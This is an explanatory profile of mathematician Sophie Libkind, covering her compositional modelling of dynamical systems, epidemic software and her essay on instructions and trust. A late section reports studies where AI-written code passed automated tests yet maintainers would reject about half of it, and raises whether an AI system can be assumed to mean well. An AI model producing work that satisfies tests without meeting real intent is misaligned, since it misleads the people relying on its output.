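# Sophie Libkind: from a Stanford mathematics doctorate to the Topos Institute and Safeguarded AI

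## Her career and the questions she works on

Sophie Libkind is a mathematician who studies how large systems arise from smaller ones, and how to reason about the whole using what is known about the parts. She earned her doctorate at Stanford University and then worked at the Topos Institute, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. She and another mathematician, David Jaz Myers, co-led the theory area of Safeguarded AI, a research programme of the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

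According to the Topos Institute's profile of Libkind, her research is motivated by "connections between continuous dynamics occurring in nature and symbolic ...". She did not start out working on AI, but her research is relevant to AI safety because checking what an AI designs can require complicated mathematical models. Suppose an AI designs a controller for a power grid, and the operators want to check the design before they switch it on. They need a model of the grid and a precise statement of what the controller should achieve. Nobody can write the model of a whole grid in one piece, so different engineers model the generators, the lines and the demand. Libkind works on the kind of problem that follows, which is making sure the pieces fit together correctly.

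Accounts differ slightly on how Safeguarded AI would use such models. Wolchover's Quanta Magazine column *Can the Most Abstract Math Make the World a Better Place?* (2026) describes formal models that have the same logical structure as the real system, for the AI to practise on. The mathematical physicist John Baez, who knows many of the participants but stayed out of the project, emphasises checking. His Azimuth post *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025) describes a process in which people specify a system precisely, an AI designs it, and software verifies that the design meets the specification.

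### Systems, interfaces and composition

A dynamical system is a set of possible states together with a rule for how the state changes over time. A heated room will do as an example. Its state is its temperature $T$, and its rule is

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = k\,(T_{\text{out}} - T) + h,$$

where $T_{\text{out}}$ is the temperature outdoors, $k$ measures how leaky the walls are, and $h$ is the warming from the heater. This system is continuous, since the temperature slides through every value on its way up or down. A thermostat is a dynamical system too, but a discrete one with just two states, on and off. Say it switches the heater on when the reading drops below 19 degrees, switches it off above 21, and otherwise leaves things as they are.

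A system's interface is the part through which it interacts with anything outside it. The room takes in heat and outputs a temperature reading, while the thermostat does the reverse. Composing the two means feeding the room's reading to the thermostat and the thermostat's heat to the room. This produces a single system whose state consists of a temperature and a switch position. A composition pattern describes how the parts are connected. It does not depend on what is inside them, so the same pattern would work for an oven and its control.

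Libkind and Myers (2025), in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, make this separation the starting point of their field. A system interacts with its surroundings only through its interface, so anyone outside the system needs to know only about the interface. They don't fix one definition of "system" because different problems need different notions, such as differential equations, automata or circuit diagrams, and a general theory should accommodate them all.

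Libkind and Myers want such a theory to provide what they call a compositionality theorem, a method for deriving facts about the composite from facts about its parts and the pattern that joins them. They concede that such facts don't always determine everything useful about the composite, and the heated room shows how that happens. With the heater always on, the room settles at, say, 30 degrees, and with it always off, at 5. The thermostat, given a fixed reading, also settles after at most one switch. When the two are joined, the temperature never settles but keeps climbing to 21 and sinking to 19. The steady states of the parts are enough to prove that the composite has none, because 30 degrees would turn the heater off and 5 degrees would turn it on. But they don't describe the cycling, which neither part does alone. Libkind and Myers suggest deriving what one can from the parts and then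 studying how the composite's behavior differs from that.

### Applied category theory and the Topos Institute

Libkind uses category theory for this, a branch of mathematics that dates from 1945. A category consists of objects and arrows between them, called morphisms. Two arrows that meet head to tail combine into one arrow, and every object has an arrow to itself that does nothing. Wolchover illustrates the idea with chess, where the objects are legal positions and the arrows are moves (strictly, sequences of moves, since two arrows in a row have to make an arrow). Category theory emphasizes relationships. As the mathematician Tom Leinster told Wolchover, a saltshaker could serve as the black king, because the piece is defined by how it moves, captures and comes under attack.

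Applied category theory applies this mathematics to problems outside pure mathematics. The better of two arguments for it is that specialists, who each know one part of an outbreak or a company, need a way to join their models that keeps the meaning of each part intact. The other, which Baez makes in the same column, is about mistakes in modelling. If an epidemiologist types "35" into ordinary software, nothing records whether that means dollars, people or doses. The complaint is fair, but it is a weak argument for category theory in particular, since a programming language that tracks units would catch the same mistake.

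Wolchover counts more than 100 mathematicians who have taken up this kind of work since 2011, and the field has its own journal and annual conference. The people these mathematicians hope to help have been slower to adopt it. Climate modellers, for instance, already have models that work well enough, even though they patch the components together without mathematical rigour. Amar Hadzihasanovic, a category theorist on Safeguarded AI, readily admits that rebuilding such models from first principles would take a lot of time before it brought any benefit. That objection has less force where no adequate model exists yet, which may be part of why AI safety attracts these mathematicians.

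The Topos Institute develops applications of category theory. Brendan Fong, its chief executive, founded it with David Spivak, a mathematician who came to the subject by thinking about databases. Its *Work* page describes its focus as "technologies of collective sense-making", meaning tools that help people turn experience and data into a shared understanding. The institute does mathematical research and builds modelling software, whose listed uses include pandemics, public health policy and reasoning about the safety of complex systems. The funders listed on its *Team* page include the AI safety donor Jaan Tallinn, the US National Science Foundation, the US military research agency DARPA, the Centre for Effective Altruism and ARIA.

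### From Swarthmore to Topos

Libkind's home page lists the early steps of her career. She majored in mathematics and computer science at Swarthmore College from 2010 to 2014, and her first listed publication, *Control Improvisation with Application to Music*, dates from 2013. She then spent a year at Cambridge on Part III, a master's course in mathematics. From 2015 to 2018 she taught computer science and mathematics at the Girls' Middle School. During those years she spoke at a forum on girls' education about teaching computer science as a required class, in a talk whose title began "No, It's Not an Elective!"

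She started her doctorate at Stanford in 2018 under the topologist Gunnar Carlsson and Jan Vondrák, who works on algorithms and optimisation. By 2020 she was presenting work on open dynamical systems (those with an interface) at category theory seminars at MIT and in Mexico, so her interest in the subject came before her job at Topos.

That job began in the summer of 2021. *Get to know our Summer Research Associates* (Fong, Libkind and colleagues, 2021) introduced her and three other newcomers, including Myers, then a doctoral candidate at Johns Hopkins, who planned to spend the summer finishing an introductory book on categorical systems theory. The announcement described Libkind's research in the same words as the institute's current profile of her, so the profile is a better guide to what she set out to do than to what she did afterwards.

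Her thesis, *Composition and computation in dynamical systems* (2023), uses composition to understand a large, complex system through the smaller modules that make it up, and abstraction to interpret a continuous system as a discrete one. This kind of abstraction has applications in computational neuroscience. For example, a neuron's voltage varies continuously, but a modeller may record only whether the neuron fired.

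Summaries of this sort are hard to get right. Suppose one records the room's temperature only as "cold", "fine" or "warm". If the room is "fine" now, whether it will be "warm" a minute later depends on its exact temperature, which the labels leave out. The current label therefore doesn't determine the next one, so the labels do not yet form a deterministic dynamical system. One would need to choose the labels or the time step more carefully, or let the rule for updating them involve chance.

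Sources differ on the date of Libkind's doctorate. Stanford's library catalogues the thesis as a 2023 PhD thesis, while the Topos Institute writes that she received the degree in 2024. Both may be right, since universities often confer a degree some months after the candidate submits, but neither institution explains the difference. Her home page still describes her as a Stanford student, and nothing on it has a date later than 2022, so she has probably not updated it since about then.

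In *Trustworthy Reification*, a blog post of 5 December 2023, Libkind (2023) mentioned that she had started at Topos as a postdoc "a few weeks ago". She was to work with Spivak on a grant about how language gets things done. By December 2025, MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors, listed her on its mentor page as a research scientist at Topos and co-lead of TA1.1, the part of Safeguarded AI that funds the mathematical theory.

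She has since left Topos, which by September 2026 listed her as "Research Scientist (Alum)". There seems to be no public account of when she left, why, or what she does now. The institute's blog index, which runs to 25 November 2026, includes no notice of her departure, and her last post there is from August 2024. If the MATS page was up to date, she left between December 2025 and September 2026. The last dated mention of her in connection with Safeguarded AI is from November 2025, when Azimuth named her among the people due to write a 300-page "thesis" on the whole framework by September 2026.

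Much of her work is joint, and four collaborators matter most for what follows:

- Evan Patterson, of the Topos Institute, co-wrote *Operadic Modeling of Dynamical Systems* (2021), on the mathematics and software for building models from parts.
- James Fairbanks, of the University of Florida, was another author of that paper, and wrote two blog posts with her on composing open dynamical systems.
- David Spivak worked with her on the postdoctoral language project. Their joint posts include one on Hebbian learning, in which connections between neurons strengthen when the neurons fire together, and one on Bayesian updating.
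- David Jaz Myers developed the double operadic theory of systems with her, and the two wrote an earlier post on graphical regular logic, a way of drawing logical formulas as diagrams.

### Mathematics as a conversation

Libkind remained interested in education after her years as a schoolteacher. According to her Topos profile, she aims to redefine what it means to "be a math person" and to bridge the languages of mathematics and science. She writes most directly about how mathematicians communicate in *Rethink math talks* (2024), a dialogue with the mathematician Priyaa Varshinee Srinivasan on the Topos Institute's blog.

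The dialogue starts from an old joke about the hour-long mathematics talk, in which most people follow the first quarter, experts the second, only the speaker the third, and only God and Gauss the last. The two authors think the joke describes a real problem. If most of the audience is lost by the end, too few people are left for a discussion, and question time shrinks to an exchange between the speaker and one or two others.

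Their remedy is a seminar for 10 to 15 people. The speaker presents for about 40 minutes, introducing one concept at a time and stopping often to check that people are following. During this part the audience only points out mistakes or asks questions they need answered to keep up. They save more exploratory and technical questions for the end, when the speaker moderates a conversation and passes on any question that someone else in the room can answer better.

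Srinivasan had tried something close to this in Tallinn, with 45 minutes of talk and 45 minutes of questions. At first she felt she had to answer everything, but she couldn't, because each question came from a different background. The session improved once she let the audience help answer. Afterwards she thought that she might not have looked impressive, but that the novices and experts had all gained something.

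Libkind was reworking the institute's weekly Berkeley Seminar at the time and wanted to try the format there, but she had two worries. The first was that keeping track of the attention of 10 to 15 people takes skill from both the group and the speaker. Srinivasan answered that speakers need confidence and care, and should drop the idea that they have to know everything. Libkind's second worry was that 40 minutes is very short for a talk that also has to supply the background. Srinivasan answered that a regular audience can build up the background over many weeks, so later talks can assume it.

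Both of them recognise that the second answer narrows the proposal a good deal. The format suits a regular seminar whose members want to get to know each other, and the two of them leave the traditional talk to conferences, where the audience is large and soon disperses. The evidence for the format is one speaker's account of an afternoon that went well, and the post came out before Libkind had tested it in Berkeley.

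## Building models of dynamical systems from parts

Scientists tend to think of a complicated model as many simple interactions put together, but lose that structure when they program it. *Composing open dynamical systems I* (Libkind and Fairbanks, 2021) gives the example of an ecologist who studies an ecosystem of a hundred species through its interactions. In an ordinary program, one interaction can become terms in several equations, so if the ecologist changes their mind about how hawks hunt, they have to find every line the change affects.

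Scientists had long drawn diagrams of how the parts of a model fit together, but the diagrams were informal, so software couldn't use them to fit or analyse the model. *Operadic Modeling of Dynamical Systems* (Libkind, Patterson and colleagues, 2021) makes the diagram a mathematical object, separate from the models that go in its boxes, so that the program can keep this structure.

### Operads and their algebras

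They chose an operad, a mathematical object that describes operations with several inputs and one output. An operad has a collection of types and, for any input types $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and output type $t$, a set of operations $O(s_1, \dots, s_n; t)$. In this work, a type is an interface, pictured as an empty box with ports. An operation is a composition pattern, drawn as $n$ inner boxes wired together inside an outer one.

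Every type has an identity operation that changes nothing, and one can reorder the inputs of any operation. The most useful feature is substitution. An operation that produces type $s_i$ can fill the slot of type $s_i$ in another operation, so a box in one diagram can contain another diagram.

In *An Algebra of Resource Sharing Machines*, Libkind (2020) compares this to Mad Libs, the game in which players fill the blanks in a sentence with nouns or verbs. The parts of speech are the types, and the sentence with blanks is an operation, which has no meaning until the blanks are filled.

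An algebra of an operad supplies the words. It assigns to each type $t$ a set $F(t)$ of things that can fill a box of that type, and to each operation $\varphi$ a function

$$F(\varphi): F(s_1) \times \dots \times F(s_n) \to F(t).$$

For dynamical systems, $F(t)$ is the set of systems with interface $t$. The function takes one system for each inner box and returns the composite. It must also respect substitution, the condition that matters in practice. In one of the 2021 paper's examples, an ecosystem has a land part and a river part, with hawks in both. A modeller can build the land and river models first and then join them, or nest the diagrams first and fill all the small boxes at once. Both methods give the same model, so two teams can work on the halves separately.

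### Directed and undirected composition

Two common styles of joining systems are directed and undirected composition. In directed composition, the output of one system feeds the input of another, as when the room's temperature is an input to the thermostat. In undirected composition, systems share variables, and their effects on a shared variable add up. In her 2020 paper, Libkind compares the directed style to passing notes and the undirected style to talking, where everyone acts on the same air and hears it. Her main theorem there puts both styles into one framework, so a model can use either or both.

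Directed composition differs from sharing even when wires run in both directions. Two systems wired to each other each have their own variable and take the other's as input, whereas two systems that share a rabbit population have a single variable for the number of rabbits.

Sharing can leave a composite of discrete systems without a next state. Libkind considers a counter that cycles through 0, 1, 2, 3 and another that cycles through 0, 1, 2, and requires their numbers to be always both odd or both even. When both counters are at 2, the first must go to 3 and the second to 0, so the composite has no next state, even though each counter is deterministic on its own. The 2021 paper avoids this problem by having discrete systems share numerical variables and add their changes, which always gives a next state.

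### A predator-prey example

The following calculation is an illustration. Its rates come from the documentation page AlgebraicJulia's *Ecosystem Models*, and the starting populations are arbitrary. Let $r$ be the number of rabbits and $f$ the number of foxes, and take three parts:

- Growth: $dr/dt = 0.3r$
- Predation: $dr/dt = -0.015rf$ and $df/dt = 0.015rf$
- Decline: $df/dt = -0.7f$

Growth and predation refer to the same rabbits, and predation and decline to the same foxes. Sharing these variables and adding the effects gives

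$$\frac{dr}{dt} = 0.3r - 0.015rf, \qquad \frac{df}{dt} = 0.015rf - 0.7f,$$

which is the standard Lotka-Volterra model of predators and prey.

A computer has to simulate such a model in small steps. The simplest method, Euler's, multiplies the current rate of change by the step size $h$ and adds the result to the current value. With $r = 10$, $f = 100$ and $h = 0.1$, the parts contribute as follows.

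| Part | Rate for $r$ | Rate for $f$ | Change in $r$ | Change in $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Predation | −15 | 15 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Decline | 0 | −70 | 0 | −7 |
| Composite | −12 | −55 | −1.2 | −5.5 |

Stepping the composite gives $10 - 1.2 = 8.8$ rabbits and $100 - 5.5 = 94.5$ foxes. Stepping each part separately and then adding the changes gives the same numbers. (One has to add the changes and not the new values. Growth alone leads to 10.3 rabbits and predation alone to 8.5, and 18.8 rabbits would be nonsense.)

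Libkind and colleagues prove that this always works for undirected systems, whatever the parts and the pattern. Earlier work had already established it for directed ones. If $F$ is the algebra of continuous systems and $G$ the algebra of discrete ones, then

$$\text{Euler}_h\big(F(\varphi)(m_1, \dots, m_n)\big) = G(\varphi)\big(\text{Euler}_h(m_1), \dots, \text{Euler}_h(m_n)\big)$$

for any models $m_1, \dots, m_n$ and any pattern $\varphi$ that joins them. The reason is simple enough: an Euler step is just $h$ times the rate, and the rates add.

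The equation usually doesn't hold for better numerical methods. The midpoint method takes half a step, finds the rate there, and uses that rate for the whole step. In the example above, it gives about 8.911 rabbits for the composite but 8.907 when the parts are stepped separately. The results differ because growth on its own reaches 10.15 rabbits at the halfway point, whereas in the composite the rabbits have already fallen to 9.4. Libkind and her co-authors acknowledge that many standard methods fail in this way, and say they want a theory of how much is lost. Their theorem also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since Euler's method is crude and both routes make the same error.

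### AlgebraicDynamics

AlgebraicDynamics, a package for the scientific programming language Julia, implements all this. It belongs to a family of category theory packages called AlgebraicJulia. Its `oapply` command takes a diagram and a list of models and returns the composite model, and `ocompose` nests one diagram inside another. The diagrams come from a companion package, Catlab, which stores each one as a small database of boxes, ports and the connections between them.

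The 2021 paper demonstrates the package on an epidemic in three cities. Each city has a model of susceptible, infected and recovered people (an SIR model), and the wires in the diagram carry people from city to city. Replacing each city's model with one that includes quarantine lowers the peak of infections everywhere and requires no change to the diagram. It is just as easy to change the diagram and keep the city models. When city 3 receives infected people directly from city 1 instead of through city 2, its peak comes earlier. With no route in from the other two cities, it has no infections. One can see from the diagram, before choosing any equations, that an isolated city's behavior won't depend on the others.

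There is some sign that other programmers use AlgebraicDynamics. Merck's tutorial *Lotka-Voltera Two Ways* connects it to a separate modelling package, AlgebraicAgents, though the example is again rabbits and foxes.

### Epidemic models with types

This approach suited COVID-19, because modellers had to keep revising their models as vaccines arrived and rules changed. In *An Algebraic Framework for Structured Epidemic Modeling* (2022), Libkind, Baas and colleagues build disease models from Petri nets. A Petri net has places, which here are groups of people, and transitions, which are events that move people between groups. In the SIR model, infection turns one susceptible and one infected person into two infected people, and recovery turns one infected person into one recovered person. The software converts a net into differential equations using the law of mass action, under which each event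 happens at a rate proportional to the product of its input populations.

To split a population into people who are quarantining and people who aren't, a modeller working by hand has to write out every combination of disease status and group, then decide which events make sense for each. The 2022 paper automates this by giving every transition one of three types: an interaction between two people, a change in disease status, or a change of group. The software then pairs the SIR model with a model of quarantine, matching only places and transitions of the same type.

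All the places have the same type, so the three disease states pair with the two quarantine states to give six compartments, such as "susceptible and quarantining". Transitions pair only with others of the same type. Infection is an interaction, and the quarantine model allows interactions only among people who are not quarantining, so only they can be infected in the combined model. Entering quarantine is a change of group, so the SIR model includes a matching transition for each disease state that leaves the state unchanged. A person can therefore enter quarantine without falling ill or recovering at the same time.

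Mathematicians call this construction a pullback. It is associative and commutative, up to relabelling, so splitting a model by quarantine and then by location gives the same result as splitting it in the other order. Types also let the software catch some mistakes. In a type system for malaria, with people and mosquitoes as separate types, it would reject a transition that turned a susceptible person into a susceptible mosquito. It would also reject transmission from mother to child, which occurs in some diseases, so the modeller needs to choose the types carefully.

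The malaria example has three parts: infection in people, infection in mosquitoes, and the bite that passes it between them. Libkind and her co-authors keep the first two fixed and try different models of the bite. Infections die out under a mass-action model but settle at a steady level under the standard Ross-Macdonald model, in which a bite can't infect somebody already infected. Adding a delay for the parasite's incubation in mosquitoes changes how infections reach that level but not the level itself. The paper's notebook gives this as a reason to prefer Ross-Macdonald.

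That preference is right, but the simulation is weak evidence for it. When few people and mosquitoes are infected, the mass-action rates in the notebook are 1,000 to 2,000 times smaller than the Ross-Macdonald rates, so infections were bound to die out. With matching rates, they would have grown without limit. The better argument is that this mass-action model is linear, so infections must either die out or grow without limit unless the rates balance exactly.

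In the paper's one comparison with a real outbreak, Libkind and colleagues fit a model with vaccinated and unvaccinated people to five months of COVID-19 infection data from the US state of Georgia. The fit's estimate of the initial population was off by about a factor of ten. They say such a mismatch would prompt a modeller to revise one of the parts, which their software makes easy, but they don't report a revised fit. They also don't use the model to forecast cases it hadn't been fitted to, or measure whether epidemiologists work faster with these tools. They do demonstrate that the software can build a model and pass it to standard tools for fitting and analysis.

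### Stock and flow diagrams

Petri nets with mass action are too restrictive for much of epidemiology. The rate of infection is often modeled as $\beta SI/N$, where $S$ and $I$ are the susceptible and infected populations, $N$ is the total population and $\beta$ is a constant. If $N$ can vary, this formula is not mass action, because mass action can multiply populations but not divide by them.

*Compositional Modeling with Stock and Flow Diagrams* (Baez, Li and colleagues, 2022), which Libkind co-wrote, uses a kind of diagram that many health modellers already knew. Stocks are quantities such as the number of infected people, and flows move people from one stock to another. Links show which stocks affect the rate of each flow, which can be any continuous function of those stocks. Fuller versions allow births and deaths, as well as named intermediate quantities, such as the total population,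 that several flows can use.

Software for these diagrams had existed since the 1980s, but it had no proper way to join two models. It also treated every diagram as a set of differential equations, which made it awkward to interpret one differently, for example as a model with random events. The new package, StockFlow, joins diagrams by merging the stocks they share, and keeps each diagram separate from its interpretation. It does not support maps between open diagrams, such as one from a detailed model to a simplified one.

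The demonstration is a simplified version of a COVID-19 model that the province of Saskatchewan used for daily reporting and the Public Health Agency of Canada used for weekly reporting on all ten provinces. It joins three diagrams, covering infection and hospital care, vaccination, and infection without symptoms. The paper simulates the simplified model with parameters for Canada's population but does not compare the output with case counts, so this was not a field test. The simplified model leaves out deaths and testing, and assumes that people without symptoms infect nobody. Baez and colleagues acknowledged that much remained to be done before ordinary modellers could use StockFlow. They were still building a graphical interface, so that users would not need to know category theory, and had only begun to train people.

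After 2022, Libkind and her collaborators extended the pairing of models by type to stock and flow diagrams. Her collaborators described this joint work in a Topos Institute talk, *Towards Compositional System Dynamics for Public Health*. *Compositional System Dynamics* (2025) develops the mathematics further and acknowledges her help.

### How continuous systems compute

Libkind opens her 2020 paper by asking how a physical device like a transistor can reliably act as part of a logic gate. Information in a logic gate passes only from input to output, but physical interactions go both ways, since every action has a reaction. She intended her framework for combining sharing with one-way signals as a first step towards explaining this. The part of her thesis on reading continuous systems as discrete ones follows the same line of thought.

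A dynamical system can store information using its attractors. In the system $dx/dt = x - x^3$, for example, $x$ tends to 1 from any positive starting point and to −1 from any negative one, so the system can store a bit that a small disturbance won't flip. Someone building a computer out of such systems would want to know how the attractors of the whole relate to those of the parts. Topos Institute's grant proposal *Structure and Dynamics of Working Language* lists this among its goals and cites Libkind's 2020 paper.

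In the summer of 2025 Libkind supervised a project on this question by Tony Wehbe, whose adviser William Kalies had suggested it. *Composition of attractor lattices* (Wehbe, 2026) starts with the easiest case, in which two systems do not affect each other. Wehbe found that even then, not every attractor of the pair is a product of an attractor of the first system and an attractor of the second.

His definition of an attractor starts with a region that draws states in. After some time, every state that started in the region or on its edge is in the region's interior and stays there. The attractor is the largest set inside the region that the dynamics maps exactly onto itself. For $dx/dt = x(1-x)$ on the interval from 0 to 1, every state except 0 moves towards 1. The attractors are the point $\{1\}$, the whole interval $[0,1]$, and the empty set, which is an attractor of every system.

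Now take two uncoupled copies, so that the joint states fill a square. The products of the parts' attractors are the empty set, the corner point $(1,1)$, the top edge, the right edge and the whole square. The pair has a sixth attractor,

$$([0,1] \times \{1\}) \cup (\{1\} \times [0,1]),$$

which is the top and right edges together. Wehbe calls it the "corner" attractor. To see where it comes from, cut a small patch around $(0,0)$ out of the square. Everything that remains moves away from the patch, so the remaining region draws states in. If one traces states backwards in time, those in the middle of the square came out of the patch, while those on the top and right edges did not. The two edges are therefore the largest set that the dynamics preserves in the region. They can't be a product, because any product that contains $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ also contains $(0,0)$.

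The extra attractor appears because some regions of the square, such as the square without its patch, can't be described by giving a separate range for each variable. Wehbe attributes the attractor to the interaction of the two systems, but they don't interact, because neither equation contains the other system's variable.

The missing attractor is the union of two products. According to Wehbe, taking all unions of products gives every attractor of the pair when time is continuous. In discrete time, this can miss some attractors. One example is a pair of lights that each switch between on and off at every tick. Each light's only attractors are the empty set and its full cycle, so unions of products give only the empty set and the set of all four joint states. But the lights stay in step or out of step depending on how they start, which gives the pair two more attractors. Wehbe left coupled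 systems, which modellers would usually want to build, for later work.

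## Instructions, trust and AI in her postdoctoral writing

In Libkind's modelling work, the software joins the parts of a model exactly as the composition diagram specifies, but instructions between people usually leave some room for interpretation. As a postdoc she worked with David Spivak on *The Structure and Dynamics of Working Language*, a project about how an abstract instruction becomes a concrete result. The project led to the blog post *Trustworthy Reification*, which seems to be her most direct published comment on AI.

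The US Air Force Office of Scientific Research funded the project. In his proposal, which the Topos Institute hosts, Spivak asks how language changes the physical world. For example, when somebody says "pass the salt", an arm and a shaker move, and salt lands in the soup. He wanted a mathematical account of this that would also cover DNA, contracts and programming languages.

Spivak calls the two sides pattern, meaning abstract structure such as a circuit diagram, and matter, the physical stuff that carries it out. He provisionally defines a working language as "a compositional symbol system that maintains alignment between matter and pattern". Composition matters in computer hardware, for example, because two physical transistors joined as they are in the diagram of a logic gate form a working gate. An engineer can therefore design a large circuit on paper and expect the hardware to match.

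### The argument of *Trustworthy Reification*

Everyday instructions determine their results much less tightly. Libkind calls turning an abstract specification into a concrete result "reification", and her post is about why people accept the gap between the two. Her fifth-grade teacher once had the class write instructions for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, then made the sandwiches while deliberately misreading anything ambiguous. Told to put the pieces of bread together, the teacher would join them with the peanut butter and jelly facing outwards, which followed the instruction literally but didn't produce the sandwich anyone wanted.

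"Pass the salt" has the same gap, though no prank is involved. The speaker doesn't specify where the salt should land, and relies on the other person knowing that it shouldn't be in anyone's hair and not being "an alien or optimal opponent".

Libkind's first instinct was to describe all this with a coarse-graining map, a function that sends each detailed result to the specification it satisfies. One such map sends collections of pixels to labels like "cat" and "sandwich". Her thesis work on reading continuous systems as discrete ones uses a similar kind of abstraction. If $c$ is the map, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the sandwiches with the fillings inside and outside, then

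$$c(r_1) = c(r_2) = \text{“bread put together”}.$$

Anyone judging by the label alone has to value both sandwiches equally. People value them very differently, so the label leaves out something they care about. Libkind concludes that the map fails to capture the shared context and trust between the person giving the instruction and the person carrying it out.

The mathematics doesn't fully support that conclusion. It proves that something is missing, but a simple ranking of sandwiches would also separate the two, and a ranking involves no trust.

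Her premise about value also holds for software. The AI evaluation organisation METR had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 AI-written code changes for *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Half of AI written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automated tests. This is a noisy measure, since they approved only 68% of a set of human-written changes that their projects had accepted. They could also reject a change because it didn't work, so some of the gap between the test results and their decisions may come from weak tests rather than from what they valued.

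### Vague prompts, then and now

In December 2023, about a year after ChatGPT came out, Libkind wrote that the lesson of the sandwich exercise was no longer true of computers. A vague request for an algorithm that sorts names by last name now produced code with sensible variable names, comments and warnings about edge cases, which the request didn't mention but a modern programmer would expect.

She was right, though sorting names is an easy test because programmers everywhere share most of the context. Local context is harder. For example, Dutch lists file Vincent van Gogh under G, while Belgian lists usually file such names under V, and nothing in the prompt shows which order the user wants.

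Current models understand incomplete requests fairly well when they can ask questions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 100 tasks based on paid freelance software jobs. Each model questioned a simulated client before building anything. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, scoring 87.5% on questions about what the client wanted, and its software passed every acceptance test on 67 tasks.

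Models do much worse when the user doesn't know what is missing from the instruction. In one example from *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a shop's checkout keeps timing out and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. The shop's logs show that most timed-out payments went through, so an agent that simply retries will charge people twice. On tasks like this, eight frontier models had success rates 53 to 67 percentage points lower than when they received the full specification. The test was severe, since the initial instruction covered at most two of the five requirements and success meant meeting all five.

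How reliably coding agents infer context also depends on the kind of context. In *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026), agents were most reliable at recovering the intent and scope of a request. They were weaker on how a particular codebase is organised and what its data mean, where OpenAI's Codex recovered only about 42% of the relevant information. Libkind's 2023 claim therefore holds for context that programmers generally share, but much less well for context specific to one project.

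### Her two conditions for trust

Libkind expected technology to accept increasingly abstract instructions, and hoped for "a virtuous cycle of trust" between people and the systems they instruct. In her view, trust depends on how the two communicate and respond to each other, and on the context they share and how it changes.

She also thinks organisations write more specific rules where there is less trust. The Topos Institute's policy on flexible work explained the purpose of each expectation and set few hard rules. She told colleagues about vacations but didn't punch a timecard. Runners at an Amazon warehouse, by contrast, have to account for their minutes. Her explanation is plausible, but a warehouse also differs from a small research institute in size and in the kind of work, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of trust.

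Neither condition requires good intentions. An opponent who shared all of a person's context and communicated fluently would be more dangerous for it. In the salt example, Libkind assumes that the other person means well. That is a safe assumption at dinner, but whether it is safe to make about an AI system is one of the main questions in AI safety.

### Could a better specification do the job?

More detail would fix the sandwich instructions. "Put the bread together with the fillings inside" distinguishes the two sandwiches, and a writer can rule out every other misreading in the same way. But when a task calls for an expert, someone who specifies every detail that might matter has already done most of the expert's work, so there's little point in hiring one.

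A better version of the objection keeps the instruction short and adds a score for each possible result. The labels then mark which results satisfy the instruction, and the scores show which of those the person prefers. I see no answer to this in the post as far as the formalism goes, since a map with scores can represent any preference that assigns numbers to results.

Libkind's post does support one reply, which is that people can't write down a score for something none of them has thought of yet. She gives the example of hiring an interior decorator. The client chooses somebody who shares or at least understands the client's taste, gives a brief, and wants the decorator to speak up if following it would make the room unusable. Because the two are different people, she writes, "we may discover missing shared context that we need to flesh out".

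There is now some evidence that this happens often. Liu and colleagues examined 100 recorded sessions between users and coding agents and found that 56% of the initial instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. Li and colleagues looked at when such requirements came up in conversations between real clients and freelancers. On average, 69% appeared in the first quarter of the conversation, so asking questions early would reveal many of them, but not all.

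The critic is still partly right. Liu and colleagues judged that 52% of the useful later requirements could have been found by examining the project carefully, without hearing more from the user. And once people have discovered a requirement, they can usually write it down, as happened with both benchmarks. Libkind's reply therefore doesn't show that shared context is impossible to specify. It is a strong argument against the idea that everything can be specified before the work starts, which is a difficulty for any programme that relies on formal specifications, including Safeguarded AI.

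### Dynamic operads

If context emerges during the work, a mathematical account of it must allow the relationship between the parties to change. Libkind ended her post by pointing to dynamic operads, which Spivak and Brandon Shapiro had introduced in 2022. A composition pattern in an ordinary operad stays the same whatever passes along its wires, whereas in a dynamic operad the pattern is itself a dynamical system whose state changes in response to what the parts send each other.

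In one example, a prediction market, a manager combines forecasts from several workers and gives more weight to the wealthier ones. Once the outcome is known, wealth moves towards those who forecast it well. If two workers start with equal wealth and gave the actual outcome probabilities of 80% and 40%, Bayes' rule leaves the first with two thirds of their combined wealth. The group can act as a single forecaster in a larger market.

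Libkind had worked on a close relative of this before her postdoc. In the Topos Institute's *When you light up, I light up* (2022), she and Spivak model Hebbian learning, and compare it to how people become friends by responding to things in the same way. Let $w$ be how much one party listens to another, $a$ the listener's current output and $b$ the other party's previous output. The new weight is

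$$w' = \beta\,(w + \alpha\,w\,a\,b),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\beta$ is a regularisation term. With $w = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$, outputs of 1 and 1 raise the weight to 0.55, while outputs of 1 and −1 lower it to 0.45.

This is a poor model of trust in an expert because it rewards agreement whether or not anyone is right. A decorator who warned a client about a bad plan would lose influence, even though the client is partly paying for such warnings. The prediction market avoids this problem by rewarding accuracy, but it needs a correct answer to check forecasts against, and there is none for how a living room should look.

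People can come to trust a group, such as an institute, as well as its individual members. Libkind and Spivak acknowledge that they have not worked out how to represent a change in someone's connection to a group. They tried letting the manager receive a summary of what the workers produce, but composition worked only if the manager received every output separately.

### Pattern runs on matter

The main joint result of the postdoc is in Libkind and Spivak (2024), in *Pattern Runs on Matter*. It describes how a finite set of instructions runs on something that persists, as an interview runs on a person or a program on an operating system. The mathematics uses polynomial functors, which look like the polynomials of school algebra. In their tea example, the polynomial is

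$$p = y^2 + y^3.$$

Each term represents a question, and its exponent is the number of possible answers. The first question is "Do you want tea?", which can be answered yes or no, and the second is whether the person likes green, black or herbal tea.

An interview is a finite tree of such questions, in which each answer determines what comes next. The interviewer offers tea and, after a no, offers it again. A second no ends the interview, while a yes leads to the question about the kind of tea. A person is a tree that can go on forever. At each point the person has an answer ready for both questions, so there are $2 \times 3 = 6$ possible combinations. Hearing a question may change the answers they give next.

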